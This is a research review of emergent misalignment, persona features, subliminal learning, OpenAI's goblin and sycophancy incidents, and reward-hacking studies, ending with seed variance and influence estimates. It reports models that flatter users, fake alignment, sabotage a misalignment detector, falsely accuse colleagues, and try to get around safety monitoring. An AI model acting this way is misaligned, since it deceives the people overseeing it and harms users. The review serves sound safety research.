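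There is some direct evidence that misalignment confined to one subject is harder to learn than general misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was more efficient and more stable to learn.

### Evidence from inside the models

To find out what fine-tuning changes, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity as it runs:

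steered activity = activity + α × feature direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ten features had strong effects in both directions. Strengthening one made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing one made misaligned copies behave better. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a part. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. Morally questionable characters, including a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

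Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their open models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved copy of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they chose to test caused misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did, so the effect of steering depends on the feature. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%.

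Making a model misbehave by steering it with a feature shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but doesn't show that fine-tuning works through it. The suppression tests are better evidence that fine-tuning does. Vetter and colleagues also found that the features fine-tuning had raised most were no more effective in steering than the others, which counts against a simple version of the persona account.

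A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning, so lost safety training can't be the main cause in that experiment. In reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became clearly more misaligned than models with it.

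Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from. On larger sets of questions, the average correlation between each pair's harmlessness scores was about 0.3, but their typical scores usually differed. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply return a model to its state before safety training.

### Does one persona explain every case?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona explanation is too general. They changed the format of training data but kept the content. In one case, a question about blood donation and its wrong answer became a request to complete a Python function. The same content caused more misalignment when written as requests for advice than as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

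They also compared the directions in which different fine-tuning sets had shifted a model's internal activity, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a 32-billion-weight version of OLMo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, and −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

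This is evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset activates the same evil character. It is weaker evidence against the version Wang and colleagues defend, because they also found that different data cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. But the two papers conflict on whether anything is shared across formats. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature more active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on code. They measured a single feature in GPT-4o, whereas Li and colleagues compared average shifts in open models, so both results could be correct.

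The kind of request matters more than its subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 fine-tuning sets. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject was usually most misaligned when tutoring in any subject, and less so when asked for a critique. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The importance of the kind of request may partly explain why insecure code has a weaker effect than bad advice, since most of the test questions ask for advice or opinions.

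### Is it a result of training for too long?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is mostly avoidable. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on secure and insecure code, usually with two seeds each. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples, in about 40 steps of 128 examples each.

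Instead of the eight original questions, each model completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The measure of misalignment was the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. Five models showed a statistically significant gap in at least one run:

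| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Last safe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 |

For each run in which the gap became significant, the last column gives the latest checkpoint before that happened. By then, the models had on average made 93% of their progress towards writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90% of that progress.

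"Late" here means after the model had learned the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned to write insecure code when it became misaligned, soon after step 8. At step 8 it was a fifth of the way through training and had seen about 1,000 examples.

A developer without access to checkpoints can lower the learning rate instead. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, which reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 and kept 97.7% of the ability to write insecure code.

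Early stopping warrants caution because a gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. In Qwen3-235B, stopping early also seems to have hidden the tendency to give misaligned answers rather than prevented it. When a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) told the model to be harmful or mentioned insecure code, the early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped copy behaved more like the one trained on secure code.

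By contrast, fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, on average after only 39% of the total fall in training loss. No early stop avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the total fall in loss. Stopping early worked better against a more distant side effect, the loss of truthfulness on general questions, which it prevented in four of the six models with a usable safe checkpoint. So "overtrained, not misaligned" is a fair description of the insecure-code runs but not of the medical ones.

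The same difference in training data explains the conflicting results on model size. Among open models trained on insecure code, only those with more than 200 billion weights were affected with both seeds. Vetter and colleagues trained on medical, legal and security advice instead and produced high rates in models with as few as 7 billion weights, so small models are not immune. Across 13 models including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the insecure-code gap was 0.67, but it depends heavily on a few very large models.

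### Looking for a run that learns only the task

If a narrow solution were easy to find, some training runs should find it. Zhang and colleagues searched for one by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others restarted it or repeatedly raised and lowered it. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. A large difference in alignment would suggest that the better-aligned run had learned something narrower.

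They found no convincing difference between the runs. The largest difference was 15.7 points out of 100 on 24 questions from a harmfulness test, but it fell to 2.1 on all 320 questions. This is what we would expect if the runs were nearly the same and only seemed to differ because the test was short, much like the test-set noise Jordan found in image classifiers. Models with lower training loss were generally more misaligned.

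This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn the task first and become misaligned later, but differences in the data and measures may explain the conflict. The schedule experiment used financial advice, which is much closer to the medical data, where stopping early failed, than to insecure code. A developer who judges by behaviour would also stop earlier than one who judges by loss, because a model can write insecure code almost every time while its loss is still falling as it learns the exact wording of the answers. The search covered only one model, one dataset and changes to the learning rate, so a narrow solution may still exist even though this route doesn't lead to one.

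### The effect of longer answers

Misalignment often seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and almost all the misalignment was gone after 35 steps with four examples each. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that good data for almost any combination of subject and task had a similar effect.

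Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether such a repair lasts. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as expected, and about 40 good examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment. Surprisingly, the model then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice, as if the repair had made it resistant.

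The resistance depended on a trivial difference in length, with the good answers much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers rewrote the answers to a similar length, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They also state that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, though the experiment shows the loss of resistance more clearly.

The title *An Emergent Mirage* overstates the results, since the original misalignment did appear. The experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, but it shows that a claim about repairing a model needs a control for answer length, because a model can learn "give long answers" and "give good answers" from the same examples. The rapid repairs in other experiments may be genuine, but Rao and colleagues give a good reason to check them.

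Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm a warning sign that Turner and colleagues had reported, a sudden change in the direction of the weight updates around the time misalignment appeared. They saw one such change at step 200, but it did not coincide with the misalignment, and many similar changes occurred in later stages.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

The evidence that emergent misalignment varies between seeds is thin. Vetter and colleagues used one seed throughout, Schreiber and Goldstein used two, and Wang and colleagues used three for each dataset in their main comparison. If one run in five turned out very differently from the rest, the chance of seeing no such run would be 64% with two runs and 51% with three. One to three runs would also be too few to show how widely McCoy's fine-tuned BERT models varied.

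Schreiber and Goldstein describe three of their models as inconsistent because the gap was significant with only one of the two seeds. That description may exaggerate the difference between seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap with the first seed was 0.99, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In all three models the gap was positive with both seeds. The results are compatible with a similar tendency in every run that a test of this size detects only some of the time.

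Some of the variation between seeds is probably real. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's gap changed sign, from 0.33 to −0.37, though both values are small. No experiment here has enough runs to show whether outcomes fall into two groups, as they did in the grammar and addition tasks.

The content of the data has a much clearer effect. Replacing good advice with bad advice in the same format sharply raised misalignment in all four models that Vetter and colleagues tested. This supports the view that what a model learns depends on its data. A fine-tuning set is small compared with the pretraining data, but thousands of examples that all push the model in the same direction are a strong training signal.

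### Was it hard to predict?

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, but it might still have been possible to predict it from information available before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict which questions would receive the most harmful answers. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the training questions and took the average. For each of 822 ordinary user requests, they then calculated

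distance = 1 − cosine similarity(request, average of training questions)

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to requests that were closer to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern doesn't arise just because some requests always get worse answers.

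The figure overstates how well the method would predict the answer to a single request. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the noise, and it uses the layer of each model that gave the best result, although many layers showed the pattern. With advice data, open-ended requests were also closer to the training questions, and such requests may leave more room for a harmful answer. The pattern still appeared with insecure code, where open-ended requests weren't closer to the training questions.

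Zhang and colleagues made a similar attempt for single questions. They used a statistical model to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the original model's activity on each question, and it explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. In one case, its typical error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the average. But they needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions to fit the statistical model, and a developer who had those scores would already know that something had gone wrong.

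Both methods predict where misalignment will appear when the training data cause it. It is harder to predict whether a new dataset will cause it. The toxic persona feature may help once training has begun. When only 5% of the data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the feature become more active, although the model still scored 0% on their test for misalignment. They knew what they were looking for when they chose the feature, so it may miss other unwanted changes.

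### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training answers in all these experiments, except some of the controls, were visibly flawed. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger effect. As Askin and colleagues summarise it, a teacher model with a trait such as a fondness for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass to the student in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning, even after researchers have filtered out anything related to misalignment.

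The effect arises when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. Training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance ε in some direction d:

teacher's weights = θ₀ + εd

This also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, because the same weights produce them. For a given input, let the matrix J list how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one gradient step of length η to reduce the squared difference (with the usual factor of ½), its weights move by

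student's step = ηε JᵀJd

To see how far this step takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · (student's step) = ηε |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. It moves towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs at all. If the teacher was changed by a gradient step on a loss that measures the trait, then to a first approximation, a small enough step by the student can't raise that loss.

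For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two weights, all starting at 0. Each model's answer to the owl question is its first weight, and its answer to a question about numbers is the sum of both. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight to 0.4, so its answer about numbers also rises to 0.4. The student then trains only on the teacher's answer about numbers. This raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.2, so its answer to the owl question becomes half the teacher's, even though it never trained on that question.

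Now suppose the student's weights start at −0.5 and 1.5. Its answer about numbers is 1, which must fall to 0.4 to match the teacher's. Both weights fall by 0.3, so its liking for owls drops from −0.5 to −0.8. Copying the teacher has moved the student further from the trait, because the two models differed in their starting weights as well as in what the teacher learned. In a real network, different starting weights also change J, so the same change in an output requires different weight changes.

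The calculation covers a single small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. It therefore shows that transfer has a favoured direction, but its strength has to be measured by experiment. Askin and colleagues started a student from the same model as a misaligned teacher and compared three ways of training it on harmless requests. In the first, the student learned from answers the teacher had written. In the second, it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In the third, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen.

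Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases. It was weakest in the first and about equally strong in the second and third, even though the student in the third case never trained on text the teacher had written. When the researchers kept the teacher and changed the data, for example to mathematics problems, the amount of misalignment changed, but the teacher still determined which subjects and tasks were affected most. A developer therefore can't make a misaligned teacher safe just by checking the text it produces.

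Subliminal learning could in principle explain some emergent misalignment, because language models wrote most of the harmful datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested this with chemistry answers written by people on the website Stack Exchange. Models trained on the most downvoted answers became broadly misaligned, and even the highest-rated answers had some effect. So emergent misalignment can occur without training on text written by a model.

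Vetter and colleagues got a different result with other human writing. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had derived from them did. The difference in format may explain the disagreement, since the chemistry data were already questions and answers. A model trained on bad answers learns to answer badly, while a model trained on a story about a villain learns to continue such stories.

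## Small rewards with wide effects in deployed models

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose flawed data to see what else would change. Developers of commercial models try to avoid such side effects, but OpenAI has published accounts of two that reached ChatGPT users. Both began with seemingly harmless rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The goblin habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, starting with GPT-5.1. In November 2025, users complained that this model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI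 didn't find this alarming at the time.

The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, Nerdy, worked by instructing the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Relative to other responses, its rate of mentions was

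(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high

If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

The instruction to be playful explains some of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the answers with those words a higher score.

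OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if training tripled the word's rate from 8% to 24% in Nerdy answers and from 0.1% to 0.3% in others, most of the new mentions would be in Nerdy answers, but the word would still be 80 times as common there as elsewhere. Training would have made the word more likely in general without making it more specific to Nerdy answers. This can happen because the same weights produce the answers in both settings.

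OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but another cause, such as a change in the other training text, could also have raised both rates of creature words together. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

### When answers become training data

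OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning later become examples for fine-tuning. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, more of them end up among the examples, and a model trained on these examples uses the word more readily. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

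Training a model on its own answers makes a habit grow only if answers with the habit are more likely to be selected. If 1% of a model's answers contain a word and a random sample of them becomes training data, the next model should also use the word in about 1% of its answers. If answers with the word are instead twice as likely to be chosen as answers without it, the odds double each round, from 1:99 to 2:99 and so on. After five rounds they are 32:99, so 24% of answers contain the word. The first round only raises the share from 1% to 2%, which would be easy to miss. OpenAI gives no figures for the strength of its loop, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

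OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on the personality instruction. It is less clear whether the reward or the reused text sustained the habit, because OpenAI hadn't dealt with either when training began.

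As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave its explanation the day after *Wired* reported the instruction.

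### The update that flattered users

The earlier case was more serious. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2025).

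The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, but users also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

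Changes to a model's rewards can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the existing rewards give an honest answer 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance by 0.25 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.15 points after either change alone, but both changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.10 points, so training favours flattery. A developer who tested each change only separately would miss this reversal.

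OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so the trial partly repeated the bias of the new reward, and a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

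OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with each change left out, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. In the shorter post, OpenAI says only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case is also weaker evidence than the goblin case that a habit can transfer from one setting to another, because rewarding users' approval leads fairly directly to flattery, and the model was being trained for ordinary conversations, where the flattery appeared.

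### From exploiting tests to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended, for example by fooling an automatic check on its work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it reward hacks. They gave a pretrained model information about weaknesses in its training tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks with these weaknesses, taken from Anthropic's own training.

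The model learned to exploit the tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human preferences repaired its behaviour in conversation but not in programming. The result resembles emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on bad answers, but here training rewarded bad behaviour that the model had produced itself. Anthropic had not released this experimental model.

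A small change to the training prompt, telling the model that exploiting the tasks was allowed, made it misbehave much less elsewhere, though it still exploited the tasks. Strict warnings against exploiting them made the wider misbehaviour worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to exploit tasks doesn't learn to connect doing so with deception and sabotage.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 103 programming problems for only 24 steps, with five runs per condition. By the end, the runs that had learned to exploit the problems did so nearly every time, and their combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Scores did not rise similarly in runs that never learned to exploit the problems, and they were about as low in runs where the prompt permitted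 exploiting them.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance, by first training the model on 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, the four runs with this preparation scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was higher, and therefore worse, than all five runs without it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the preparation had no effect, the probability that its four runs would get the four highest scores is 1 in 126. The documents had already raised the score on one test before reinforcement learning began, which accounts for part of the gap.

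Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the weaknesses, all four learned to exploit the tasks under most settings, but even the most misaligned of these runs misbehaved in only 4.0% to 6.4% of cases, averaged over six tests. Some models that had learned about the weaknesses from artificial documents misbehaved more often. The table compares pairs of runs that differed only in the seed. In the test on the right, the model can gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague.

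| Model and source of information | Average of six tests | False accusation test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| OLMo 7B, documents and prompt | 10.1% and 14.8% | 44% and 71% |
| OLMo 32B, documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

The averages in each pair are fairly close, but the two smaller models differ by more than 25 points between seeds on the accusation test. If each figure comes from more than about 30 trials, sampling alone would rarely produce such a gap. The seed therefore seems to affect what form the misbehaviour takes, although two runs per condition are too few to measure how much. The choice of model made a larger difference. Neither of the two OpenAI models in the study learned to exploit the tasks from documents alone. Permission in the prompt also had no measurable benefit, so that remedy may not work for every model.

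Researchers at Anthropic later trained a much larger model on 80 of the company's real training tasks with known weaknesses. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report that in simulations the model attacked computer systems without permission and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to satisfy a grader. It never made unauthorised attacks before this training. When there was no clear grader to satisfy, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research. A test without a grader would therefore have missed the change. The change was narrower than in the 2025 study, even though both models had learned to exploit real training tasks.

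### Would another run have turned out the same way?

OpenAI's two cases are valuable because they involve real products, but OpenAI explained each one after the fact and reports no repeated runs. The cases show that a reward can have effects its designers didn't foresee, but not that training is sensitive to the seed. The successive GPT models aren't independent repeats of the goblin result, because text written by one model may have been used to train the next.

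*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), which Zhong calls a toy project, is closer to a test of sensitivity to the seed. Zhong trained a Qwen model with two billion weights by reinforcement learning, using the model's own ratings as rewards. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9. Zhong tried two ways of asking for the rating, with 30 seeds for each. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different personas. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

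Chance in the early answers could have such a large effect here because the answers weren't judged by a fixed standard outside the model, which would have made the runs more alike. The Nerdy reward, by contrast, favoured creature words in most of the datasets and would presumably do so again in a new run, so a second GPT-5.4 trained with it would probably also have used them often. The word it used most might not have been "goblin", if that word became common in the first run only because it appeared in a few early answers that scored well.

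## Can the result of a training run be predicted or controlled?

The direct way to find out whether GPT-5.4's goblin habit was bound to appear would be to train the model again, but repeating a run of that size is very expensive, so developers want to learn what they can with less computation. They may want to repeat a run exactly, learn the range of results a recipe can give, or steer training towards a particular result. A fixed seed helps with exact repetition but does little for the other two aims.

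### Repeating a run exactly

A run is bitwise deterministic if training again produces the same weights down to the last bit. For this, the developer has to fix the seed, keep the same software and the same type and number of chips, and use versions of each operation that always add numbers in the same order. If a chip fails and training has to resume from a saved copy, the developer also has to restore the state of the random number generator and continue from the same point in the data.

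Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because rounding varies with batch size, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. The rest of the answer then differs, and so does the next update to the model's weights. Batch-invariant operations prevent this by adding up the numbers for each answer in the same order, however many other answers share the batch.

The main drawback of deterministic training is that it is slower, because the fastest way to split up a sum depends on the sum's size and on which processors are free. Summers and Dinneen measured a 15% loss of speed, but the figure could be quite different for a large language model on other chips.

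Exact repetition helps developers find bugs, but it doesn't make a result typical. If one seed in ten gives a bad model, a developer who picks that seed will get the same bad model every time. Using the same seed for two training recipes doesn't make the comparison fair either. Training amplifies even a one-bit difference, so changing the recipe also changes how chance affects the result.

### How many runs a comparison needs

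The researchers behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* learned this late. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, and when its accuracy didn't improve, they spent weeks building five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
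| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had measured. This difference invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

The number of runs needed to detect an effect follows from how averages behave. If runs of one recipe have variance σ², the average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. Its standard error is the square root of this, σ√(2/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, researchers count a difference as real only if it exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. To detect a true effect Δ in 90% of experiments, Δ must lie another z₂ = 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold:

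Δ = (z₁ + z₂) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of seeds for each recipe, or "arm", of the comparison:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / Δ²

The three Greek runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. At that spread, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per arm (2 × 3.24² × 4.4² / 6.3² ≈ 10.2), and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With one run per arm, two recipes would have to differ by more than 12 points for the difference to count as real.

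These seed counts are very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% range for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The formula also works best when results follow a bell curve. In the Greek study, two runs scored about 76 and one scored far lower, and the researchers suspect that training sometimes fails, perhaps in one run out of three. If so, the share of failed runs matters more than the average. Finding rare failures also takes many runs. If one run in ten fails, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

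The researchers also concluded that careful data selection made no difference, because training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5 and training on the same number of random examples gave 69.0. If each score comes from a single run, this comparison couldn't reliably have detected even a ten-point benefit, so the similar scores don't rule out that selection helps.

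One effect on accuracy was still detectable, although it was smaller than the gap between seeds. A second phase of training, which added examples without written reasoning, changed accuracy by 6.9 points across 15 separately trained models. The models also differed in other ways, but all of them contributed to this comparison, so much of the noise averaged out. Developers who already train many variants can compare them in the same way, which takes far fewer training runs than repeating every variant 11 times.

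### Estimating the effect of a change in the data

A developer may want to know how a model would have turned out without certain training examples. Retraining without each group of examples in turn would take far too long, so developers can use influence estimates, which are meant to predict the result from a single run.

Give every training example an importance, a number that multiplies its loss. It is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. Let f be the trained model's loss on some test question. The influence of an example is the slope of f as its importance rises, so

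predicted change in f from removing a group = −(sum of the group's influences)

This works for the network with a single weight when it is trained on its two examples in the original order. If f is the final weight, then after one pass f is 1.82 and the slope for the first example is 0.72. Subtracting the slope from f gives an estimate of 1.10 for a run without that example, which is exactly right.

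After two passes, f is 2.26 and the slope is 0.81, so the estimate is 1.45, but the true result is 1.19. The straight-line estimate is wrong because the first example now affects training twice, and its effect in the second pass depends on what it did in the first.

Chance limits even a perfect method. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (estimate − average result)² + variance between seeds

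A better method can improve the estimate of how a change in training data affects the loss on average, but it cannot reduce the variance between seeds. If removing some examples changes the loss by less than a new seed does, even a correct estimate of the average effect will poorly predict the loss of any one retrained model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore ask how one specific run would have turned out with different data and everything else fixed, including the seed, which eliminates the variance between seeds.

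Even with a fixed seed, the slope may be useless for predicting the effect of removing an example. The one-bit experiment of Summers and Dinneen implies a slope in the millions, which can hold only for tiny changes before the curve bends. Removing an example changes its importance from 1 to 0, and on a curve that jagged, the slope at 1 can't be used to predict the value at 0.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found that metagradients, their term for slopes through the whole of training, were often infinite and generally unhelpful in standard training. To look for smoother procedures, they trained a network three times: on the original data, with a small change to the data, and with twice that change. If training is smooth, most of the network's weights shift in the same direction between the second and third runs as they did between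 the first and second.

They tried this on a 9-layer image classifier. It became smoother with wider layers, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalisation placed before the nonlinear units instead of after them. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom found an even simpler remedy. They train normally for a few hundred steps and measure influence only from then on. This fits the evidence that training is most sensitive at the start, but the estimates leave out the data's effect during those first steps.

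The program computes the slopes by working backwards from the finished model and adding up each batch's contribution. This requires the network's state at every step, which is too much to store, so the program saves a few states and recreates the others by training again from the nearest saved one. This works only if training is deterministic, since otherwise the recreated states would belong to a different run.

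Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted loss on test examples with the actual loss. For the image classifier on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods, which only approximate the slopes. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion weights that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, where the older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line estimate had to extend further from the original training set.

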